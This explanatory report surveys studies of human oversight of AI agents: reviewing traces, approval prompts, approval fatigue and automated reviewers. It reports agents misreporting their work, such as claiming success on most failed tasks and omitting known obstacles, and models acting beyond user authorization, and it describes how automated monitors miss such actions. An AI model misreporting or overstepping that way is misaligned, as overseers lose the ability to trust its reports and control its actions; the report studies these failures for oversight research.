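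Participants in the simulated errands had little to lose beyond a bonus of five pence, and those on the manipulative websites used made-up personal details. A director whose customers and colleagues will receive the email has more reason to check it, but also has other work to do, whereas the participants had set aside time to supervise an agent.

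## Experiments on reviewing the record of finished work

Someone directing an agent can let it finish and read its trace afterwards. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people try Magentic-UI, eight wanted to work this way and do something else while it ran. Reviewing afterwards works only if people can find the agent's errors in the trace. The researchers tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents.

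### Errors that people missed in a full trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, which divided their attention much as an ordinary working day would. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. The trace showed the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
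| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These results measure how the person and the agent performed together. They show how easily a person with the full trace available missed a wrong result. They don't estimate how often agents fail, because the researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors.

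In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the log, which listed three added items, but the cart held only two. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed because it did not scroll down to the site's appetizer section, although the heading was in view. One participant noticed that a recipe was missing but decided that five out of six was probably good enough.

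The aquarium task asked how much two adults with children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets, if they visited four times in a year. The calculation is simple:

`savings = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − annual passes`

The hard part was finding the right prices. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. If one child needs a youth ticket, an estimate $5 too high adds $20 to the savings. Only three of the six people affected noticed, and none of those three got the correct answer.

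Two other assumptions affected the result. One concerned ticket prices, which changed from day to day. The three people who noticed this each wanted a different remedy: the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents can claim a different price. Two people noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

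The finished answer was a sum of money, and nothing in it showed that one of the prices behind it was a guess. The same is true of the $620,000 in the sales report. Several participants reviewed mainly the final result, or opened the trace only when something in the result looked unlikely. That habit catches only errors that make the result look absurd. One person noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and trusted it anyway.

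Nine of the 12 participants found the text, screenshots or plans too long, repetitive or hard to understand, which made reading everything unattractive. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

### Three ways to shorten the record

If the full trace is too long, a summary might help, provided it keeps the details that expose an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand and gave them to 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. Participants judged whether a finished answer was correct and could always open the full trace.

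The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes connected by arrows. The citation version explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification had one list of the requirements for a correct answer, each checked or unchecked, and another of the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
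|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 7 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 9 minutes |

On wrong answers, only three judgments separate each summary from the next. Each summary was also tested on different tasks, so the requirements list may have had easier ones. People took the longest with the requirements list, so part of its lead could come from the extra effort. The comparison was used to choose a design to develop further and is too small to establish a ranking.

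The more reliable finding is that when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by how reasonable the agent's process looked. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A summary of the process can look the same whether the agent did the steps well or badly. For the aquarium, a flowchart would show the agent finding ticket prices, finding pass prices, multiplying by four and subtracting. That method is correct even if the agent guessed the youth price. For the sales report, the boxes would be labelled "open workbook", "total by region", "write summary" and "email managers", whether or not the agent included the refund condition and whichever Dana Reyes it emailed. A director who approves the flowchart has checked the method but learned almost nothing about how the agent carried it out.

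A process summary can expose a flaw in the method. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the flowchart had no step for checking whether the author of a review had a child. But readers have to think of the missing step themselves, because the flowchart doesn't show it.

Screenshots could also reassure people without good reason. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing the information they would have relied on themselves. Another complained that citations steer the reader toward the agent's sources, when many others on the web might disagree. Screenshots likewise show only what the agent looked at.

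The specification starts from the requirements the answer has to meet, so the reader can compare the result with them. It also showed what the agent couldn't find. According to one participant, the other two summaries conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any." But people using the specification lost track of what had happened. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

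### Faster review with the same catch rate

In the last of the three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace and linked them. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, depending on whether the agent had met it, left it unsettled or contradicted it. Clicking one highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four finished answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely.

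The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, a measure of effect size. It expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which makes it possible to compare effects measured in seconds with effects measured on a rating scale:

`g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the ordinary trace) / s`

Here *s* is the combined standard deviation of the two sets of results, and *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. People who caught an error took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface, a difference of −41 seconds. The combined standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is −0.67 standard deviations, or −0.65 after multiplying by *J*. The minus sign means that people were faster with the new interface. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small,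 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to catch an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

With the new interface, correct judgments rose from 35 of 48 to 37 of 48. The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either version, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers. The new interface probably saved some time, although the interval includes zero.

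The result for confidence is more worrying. People who missed an error rated their confidence slightly below the middle of the scale with the ordinary trace, but above it with the new interface. A director who feels unsure about a total may ask a colleague before forwarding it, and that chance to catch the error is lost if the trace has removed only the doubt. This finding rests on only 11 missed errors per version, some of which may have come from the same person, and its interval barely excludes zero.

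The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed. They had set the marks according to the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. An automated version could easily make the same mistake. People also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. In the sales report, the regional totals would add up to the company total and the figure in the email would match the workbook even with the refunded orders included.

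Many participants used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the two versions. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, especially for unimportant tasks. The 54% figure may therefore be higher than it would be with either trace in an office.

### Hidden defects behind passing checks

Confidence was an equally poor guide in a larger experiment with a coding agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to have an agent write short functions, one at a time. Participants could read the code, change it, run it with their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it, and the researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

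Each participant did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly failed the checks in another, and passed them in the third despite a hidden defect that the researchers had planted. The researchers measured oversight in three ways that are easy to confuse.

| Measure | How the researchers measured it | In the sales report |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight: how well people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 | The director feels sure that the total is right |
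| Behavioral oversight: what they visibly did to check | Reading code, reopening the requirements, running tests, questioning the agent | The director opens the workbook and clicks on several cells |
| Effective oversight: whether they found and fixed the defect | Fixed or not fixed | The northern total changes to $589,000 |

The catch rate, which corresponds to effective oversight, was 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect than when they missed it.

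People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the 16 people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager could learn something from a director who says "I checked this one less carefully than usual", but not from comparing the director's ratings with a colleague's.

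Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt at oversight got. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, people showed behavioral oversight, meaning they did at least one check beyond the required one.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way and missed the defect | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
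| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The largest group of failures came from general checking, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its code. Such checks look diligent in a usage record but do little to find errors unless somebody has thought about what could be wrong.

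#### A planted error that ignored refunds

One of the hidden defects was almost the same as the refund error in the sales report. The function had to add up members' charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the defective code ignored refunds. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero. An ordinary example or a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't.

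The director could run a similar test on a copy of the workbook by adding a northern order for $1,000 and marking it "Refunded". If the total rises from $620,000 to $621,000, the formula counts refunded orders. This test takes less than a minute and doesn't require reading a formula, but the director has to think of checking refunds.

Nine of the 12 people who got this defect fixed it, the best result for any of the six defects. The worst result was one of 12, for code that merged two classes when one ended exactly as the other began. The overall catch rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The refund result also doesn't fully apply to the sales report, because the programmers' written brief told them how to treat refunds and the director's request didn't mention refunds.

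Skill in the work seemed to help. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Someone who knows the spreadsheet would therefore probably be a better reviewer of an agent's workbook than the office's most frequent user of the agent.

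People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that gap must be repair time, so it doesn't prove that slower review catches more defects. They also spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. A company that measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could therefore mistake its most careful reviewers for idle ones. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably predict whether someone would catch the defect.

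#### How long a failure keeps people alert

Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. They didn't check more often afterwards, but the share who recognized the hidden defect rose from 31% to 54%.

Feedback may have caused this, but practice or suspicion could also explain it. One participant concluded there might be "a trap in the questions". The agent's first attempt was defective in two-thirds of tasks, so suspicion was far more useful than it would be with an office agent that is usually right.

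A visible failure during a round had a much shorter effect, if it had one at all. Participants as a group caught close to 40% of hidden defects both before and after the visible failure. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after it, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between.

Only six people were in the group with a correct task in between, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, but it fits what people said in interviews before the experiment. One recalled that an invented article in an AI's list of sources "snapped me out of it". If a single good result restores the old habits, an agent's obvious failure on the October report will do little to make the director careful in November, after dozens of smaller jobs have gone well.

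### Whether the agent's own account can be trusted

Even careful readers of a trace depend on it being accurate. Usually, the software around the model records part of the trace, such as screenshots, saved files and the commands the agent sent, and the model writes the rest, including explanations and the final report. In the pizza task, the written log had the wrong number of items, while the cart in the browser had the right number.

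The agent's final claim of success is especially uninformative. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran a computer-use agent on 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, the predecessor of OSWorld 2.0. The agent failed 71 of them. In 64 of those failures (90%), it ended by claiming success, and in 61 of the 64 it acknowledged no obstacle. It never declared a task a failure. In the other seven, it ran out of steps or the model provider's content filter stopped it.

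The agent claimed success 331 times and was right 267 times, or 81% of the time. Its success rate over all the tasks was 80%, so the agent's report of success gives a reader almost no information about whether it succeeded.

Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, but an agent that misunderstands a task may not detect that it failed. For example, it might include refunded orders in a total and report, without intending to deceive, that it totaled November sales. That report accurately describes what the agent tried to do but doesn't help a reviewer find the error.

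An agent can also run into an obstacle and leave it out of its report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that the two new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had already dropped the planned October release of an earlier model because, in tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission and failed to disclose accurately which actions it had or hadn't taken.

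These omissions matter for office work because the same models are getting better at producing documents that look finished. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company trained GPT-6.2 Astra to make slides, spreadsheets and documents that more closely follow the conventions of fields such as sales and accounting. If a person compiling the report couldn't open a separate file containing the western region's orders, they would probably say so. An agent that didn't mention the file could produce a polished page with a western total based only on the orders it found, and nothing in the layout would show that some were missing.

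### What a useful trace contains

The experiments suggest organizing the trace around the result, with the full list of steps available underneath. For the sales report, the top of the trace might contain these entries.

| Part of the trace | Example | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | "Total for each of the four regions: done" | A missing region, but neither of the two errors |
| Assumptions | "Counted every November order, including those marked Refunded" | The refund error |
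| Assumptions | "Found two contacts named Dana Reyes and chose the one at an outside company" | The wrong recipient |
| Information not found | "No instruction on whether refunded orders count as sales" | The question the director never answered |
| Links to the evidence | The formula, the Status column and the full email addresses | Any claim above that doesn't match what the agent did |

The requirements alone would be of little help here. The agent produced four totals and sent four emails, so every entry would have a green check. The assumptions are more useful because they record the choices that the request left open. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies particularly liked them, and two used them to find errors. One participant suggested listing the most important assumptions first, which would help a director who reads only the top few lines.

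Information that the agent looked for and didn't find needs its own entry, separate from requirements that it contradicted. The reader needs to supply a youth price that the agent couldn't find, whereas a price for the wrong day needs correcting. Participants also wanted to know which sources the agent had left out and what other options it could have chosen. A step list usually omits this because it records only what the agent did.

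The entries are claims, so the reader needs links to check them against something the model didn't write. The director can see what actually happened by following a link to the cell with the formula or to the address in the sent message, whereas a link to the agent's own explanation would only repeat the claim.

Writing a good list of assumptions is harder than displaying one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the lists and highlights for their summaries and new interface by hand. An agent that never considered refunds, for example, may leave out its assumptions about them. When a trace listed few or no assumptions, two participants suspected that it was missing details, which seems sensible.

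OpenAI's advice for GPT-6.2, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, includes prompts developers can use to tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, keep working and state what it assumed, but to stop and ask when it is blocked or the user has to make a decision. The guide also suggests having the model write its final response for someone who hasn't followed its progress updates, without abbreviations left over from the work. A director returning from a meeting is in roughly that position. But the model can fail to follow these instructions, just as it can fail to follow a request to ask for approval.

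Ordinary software could supply some of the entries without relying on the model's judgement or interpreting a term such as "sales". It could list the columns that a formula doesn't use, flag a name that matches two contacts, mark addresses outside the company and report files that failed to open. A note that the totals don't use the Status column would give the director something specific to question, which many of the programmers who checked only in general terms never found. Too many notes would again produce a trace that nobody wants to read, so the program would have to report only gaps that could change the result.

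Some participants also asked to correct the problems they found, either by changing an assumption and having the agent redo the affected work, or by returning to the faulty step and continuing from there. For a spreadsheet, this would make reviewing afterwards similar to the step-by-step editing that PISTA offers during the work. For an email, the correction would come too late unless the software held the message as a draft until the director had read the trace.

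## An experiment with dangerous requests planted among approval prompts

For email, much therefore depends on the prompt before sending. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports a large experiment on how often people refuse a harmful action when prompted to approve it. The experiment used a coding agent, and the dangerous requests were shell commands, which are typed instructions that a computer carries out directly, such as to delete a folder or upload a file.

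### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

The experiment changed only the text on the screen. Clicking "approve" did not run the displayed command, so testers' mistakes could be counted without causing damage.

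The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. If they had known, they would probably have searched every prompt for a trap, as some of the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues began to do. Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt, so nobody could learn from one to expect another. This makes the experiment closer to ordinary use, where nearly all requests are harmless, than experiments in which a third or more of the items are faulty.

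### What people and the automated reviewer caught

People refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%, plus or minus about two percentage points). An automated reviewer, a second AI model that checks the agent's actions before they run, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the reviewer had allowed. If people refused 143 commands in total, then people and the reviewer both stopped the other 137.

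| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the person or the automated reviewer were enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the automated reviewer would have stopped alone, and 76 points more than these people would have stopped alone.

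People refused 6, or about 5%, of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's. The commands that got past the reviewer probably also looked the most harmless to people.

The 0.6 points might underestimate what a person could add, because the testers had to answer all the routine prompts that an automated reviewer would have removed. Someone who sees only a few prompts a day may read them more carefully. But even if people had caught 17% of the 116 commands, about their rate early in a session, the combined catch rate would have been just under 91%.

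In the earlier example of an email to 40 people, the "Send" prompt would still be worth about $4 at a catch rate of 13.6%. If an automated reviewer had already stopped 89% of the harmful emails and the person caught 5% of the rest, the prompt would lose about $1 each time. These rates may not apply to email.

### Approval fatigue within a session and over months

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, which Turan had to assume in the simulation.

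Turan's simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable until fatigue set in, but the real testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Showing people fewer prompts might keep them catching about 17%, but fatigue can't explain why they caught so few at the start.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't report how the timing of the swap was decided. If the timing was random, the comparison is fair. But if fast clickers were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, the late group would have contained more careless people, and their carelessness, rather than fatigue, would explain some of the decline.

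*Habituation at the Gate* looked for a similar change over months instead of within one session. Across 11,429 reviews by 400 people, the average number of comments on individual lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, as the approval rate rose. The typical size of the code changes stayed about the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

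That pattern makes general leniency an unlikely explanation, and the drop in comments suggests reviewers were inspecting less. Anthropic's experiment also avoids the question of whether the agents' code had improved, because approving the planted command was always wrong.

### Testers with little at stake

The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a destructive command couldn't damage anything they owned. They may also have assumed that whoever set up the study had made it safe. People might be more careful with their own files.

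*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers, gives some reason to doubt that worry alone makes people careful. About two-thirds of them were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets or personal data, and 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or questionable practice involving agents. This awareness was not associated with more careful approval. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The answers are self-reported, so they don't show what share of dangerous requests people catch, but they suggest that the testers' behavior wasn't just caused by the test environment.

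It is also unclear how well the testers understood shell commands. They are "paid professional testers" in the article's text but "paid developers" in its chart caption, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. If many of them couldn't tell what the command would do, the 13.6% reflects their knowledge as well as their attention.

#### A game in which players expected threats

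People do much better when they are looking for danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyzes more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands and 35% of the commands that read files outside the task, such as stored passwords.

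The game's conditions differed from those of Anthropic's study. Players knew that some commands were threats, threats made up about 34% of the commands they saw, and many of the players had probably come from a programmers' forum where the game attracted attention. But the gap between the two results suggests that people's ability to recognize dangerous commands isn't the only limit on how many they catch. Someone who has just approved 30 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

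### How many safe commands were refused

The study doesn't report how often the testers or the automated reviewer refused safe commands. The automated reviewer may have been much stricter than the testers with all commands, which would account for part of its lead.

About 35% of the game's players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players refused a routine command to clear out old build files 45% of the time. They would presumably have refused fewer safe commands if threats had been rarer.

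In an earlier test, the automated reviewer had a false alarm rate of 0.4%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer with that false alarm rate and the 89% catch rate would stop about 9 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones in every 10,000 actions. That is probably acceptable if the agent can find another way to do the safe ones, but it would be a nuisance if each false alarm delayed an email to a customer.

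Anthropic also benefits from a result that favors fewer prompts. The same article promotes longer unattended work and reports that teams using the automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes. It doesn't say who wrote the dangerous commands or how many different ones there were. If the commands came from the categories of harm the automated reviewer is instructed to block, the reviewer had an advantage it wouldn't have with less familiar mistakes.

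The experiment does have a large sample and a known right answer, both of which most studies of human oversight lack. The difference is also very large, since even if the testers had caught four times as many commands, their catch rate would have been 54%, still far below 89%. The objections therefore cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the conclusion that routine approval of shell commands is a weak safeguard.

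Nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of the experiment. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but notes that the automated reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, mainly those about instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

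### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the automated reviewer. This version reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check decides whether to block it.

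That version missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The 0.4% false alarm rate comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' ordinary work.

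In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic wrote that the system was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure."

The agent goes back to asking a person after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. That person, who has been away from the task, then has to judge a series of actions the reviewer has already flagged as suspicious.

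Other automated reviewers may perform very differently. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested one called TS-Guard. It blocked at least one command in 87% of the tasks in one set, but it blocked the command that caused the harm in only 9% of the dangerous tasks.

### From the experiment to the default setting

Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that automatic approval became the default for new Claude Code sessions on 14 August for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, unless a user or administrator has chosen another. The documentation warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety", and the August article still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

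In a note added to the August article on 22 October, Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. The change therefore affects people who use the agent for email and documents. Anthropic also stated in the note that the article's data apply specifically to Claude Code, and it included no catch rates for office work.

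Anthropic still uses human approval prompts in Claude Duet, an agent closer to office work that monitors connected accounts and handles business tasks while the user is away. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), Duet asks for approval before sending potentially sensitive messages, making payments or deleting information, and shows the content and the recipients. A separate automated check also runs. Anthropic told users it would keep adjusting how often Duet asks, to limit approval fatigue.

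Other companies are also trying to reduce the number of prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Perplexity and Anthropic named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

### Why email and spreadsheets may differ

A sales director can read an email preview without technical training and knows the recipients. The agent may also ask about only five actions in a whole report, so fatigue has little time to build up. Both are reasons to expect a higher catch rate than for shell commands. But the experiment's commands were clearly dangerous, while an email to the wrong Dana Reyes looks normal, so a director who sees only the name may do no better than the testers.

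The automated reviewer would have its own trouble with that email. If it works as Anthropic described, it would receive the address but not the contact list with two people named Dana Reyes. The director's request would also be the kind of partial consent that misled the earlier version. But Anthropic designed the reviewer to block a similar action, in which a user asked an agent to cancel a job and the agent chose the one with the closest matching name.

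The refund formula is a harder case still. Claude Code lets the agent edit files in its working folder without automated review, partly because programmers can inspect and reverse the edits later. Under the same rule, the formula would go into the workbook unchecked. The reviewer doesn't look for this kind of error anyway, so automated approval would remove the person's judgement about the number without replacing it.

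### A simulated day of email, calendar and travel

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest existing study to an office version. In it, 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was traveling. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

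The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and let through 94.1% of the required ones. These results are close to the invented figures for the attentive reviewer in the example of the email to 40 people, who caught 60% of harmful actions and wrongly refused 5% of good ones. The share blocked is also far higher than the 13.6% for shell commands. But more than a third of the actions were unrequested, the whole simulated day took only a few minutes, and nothing real was at stake.

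Approval rates also varied widely by action. When asked about every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved the public post. Some people may have welcomed the call, so the study measures whether people hold an agent to its instructions rather than whether they notice a mistake.

In another group, a model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It flagged ten of the 18, including all seven unrequested ones, but people then blocked only 54% of those seven. Automatically blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required.

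It therefore matters whether a system blocks an action or asks a person about it. Anthropic's automated reviewer usually blocks. In GitHub Copilot's assisted mode for programmers, a model approves clearly safe requests and leaves the rest to a person, according to Thomas in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*. This interrupts people less often, but for the actions that matter most, the system still depends on how often they catch dangerous ones.

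Fewer prompts didn't guarantee more careful answers. Yan had a third group set standing rules in advance, which reduced the prompts they answered to an average of 10.9, instead of 18. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the third group was asked only about the kinds of action they had set to "ask".

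### An office version of the experiment

An office version would need people who know the business, working on their own reports over several weeks with an agent that is usually right. They would agree in advance to a study of how they work with the agent, without learning which behavior it measures. At a random point, the researchers would alter one of the agent's actions for each person. Some would get an email addressed to a customer who shares a colleague's name, and others a formula that leaves out the refund condition. The mail system would hold the altered email even if the person approved it, and the researchers would restore the formula before anyone used the total.

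The experiment should vary what the prompt shows, such as names or full addresses, and a summary of the change or the formula itself. It should also record how often people refuse correct actions and how long they take, and run an automated reviewer on the same actions. With about 105 people in each of two groups, one shown the altered action early and the other late, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% at the usual level of statistical significance.

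For the refund error, each person would also have to write down before the study what counts as a sale in their department. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell a director who overlooked the missing condition from one who had always included refunds.

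## How often people approve, reject and interrupt in deployed products

Records from deployed products cover people doing their own work with their own files at risk, which experiments with paid testers can't do. But nobody knows which of the recorded approvals were mistakes. The largest published records come from Claude Code, a coding product, so they mostly cover programmers answering prompts about shell commands and file edits, not office workers answering prompts about emails.

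### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97% and didn't explain the increase. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. The group of people answering prompts may also have changed, because some users will have switched to the automatic mode that Anthropic launched on 24 March (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

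Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 1% of the proposed actions were bad, a perfect reviewer would refuse 1% of prompts. Claude Code's users refused about 3%, three times as many. Many of their refusals presumably had nothing to do with danger. A programmer may refuse a harmless command because it is slow or because they have changed their mind.

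A reviewer can approve nearly everything in ordinary use and still catch most of the harmful actions it reviews. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex inside the company. In manual mode, 720 of them would have interrupted a person for approval. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of these, or 99%. In a separate test on artificial cases, it refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent overstepped what the user wanted.

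The evidence that people review prompts carelessly comes from the experiment with planted commands, where testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The 97% figure doesn't settle the question, because it is consistent with both careless and excellent review.

A long run of approvals is also a poor guide to what a person wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than a deliberate choice. If an office agent stopped asking about outgoing emails because a director had approved the last 50, it might be sending emails unreviewed because the director was tired, not because the director had decided to allow it.

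### People reject plans far more often than actions

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for individual actions. Anthropic treats this as evidence that people review plans more carefully. That seems likely, since a plan is in plain language, comes before the person has turned to other work, and settles the direction of the whole task in one decision.

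But users may reject a good plan just to ask for a different one, since programmers often have several reasonable ways to solve a problem. He and colleagues found that people trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones, and that their edits sometimes made a correct plan worse. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how well they judge them.

Independent records show a similar concentration of objections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. Handing over a finished plan made up only 0.1% of the agent's recorded operations but was the last operation in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. Some of these may be rejected plans that the log records as interruptions.

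Copilot Cowork and the newer version of Claude's browser extension have no such step, so a director using either one for office work never gets the kind of prompt that programmers reject most.

### Rules and settings that remove the prompts

An approval rate covers only the prompts that people see. By default, Claude Code originally asked before every file change and shell command, and many users found ways to avoid this. Anthropic's August article gives three measures.

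| What users did | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users, as of June 2026 |
| Switched off prompts at some point, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started with prompts switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |

The share of users with such a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

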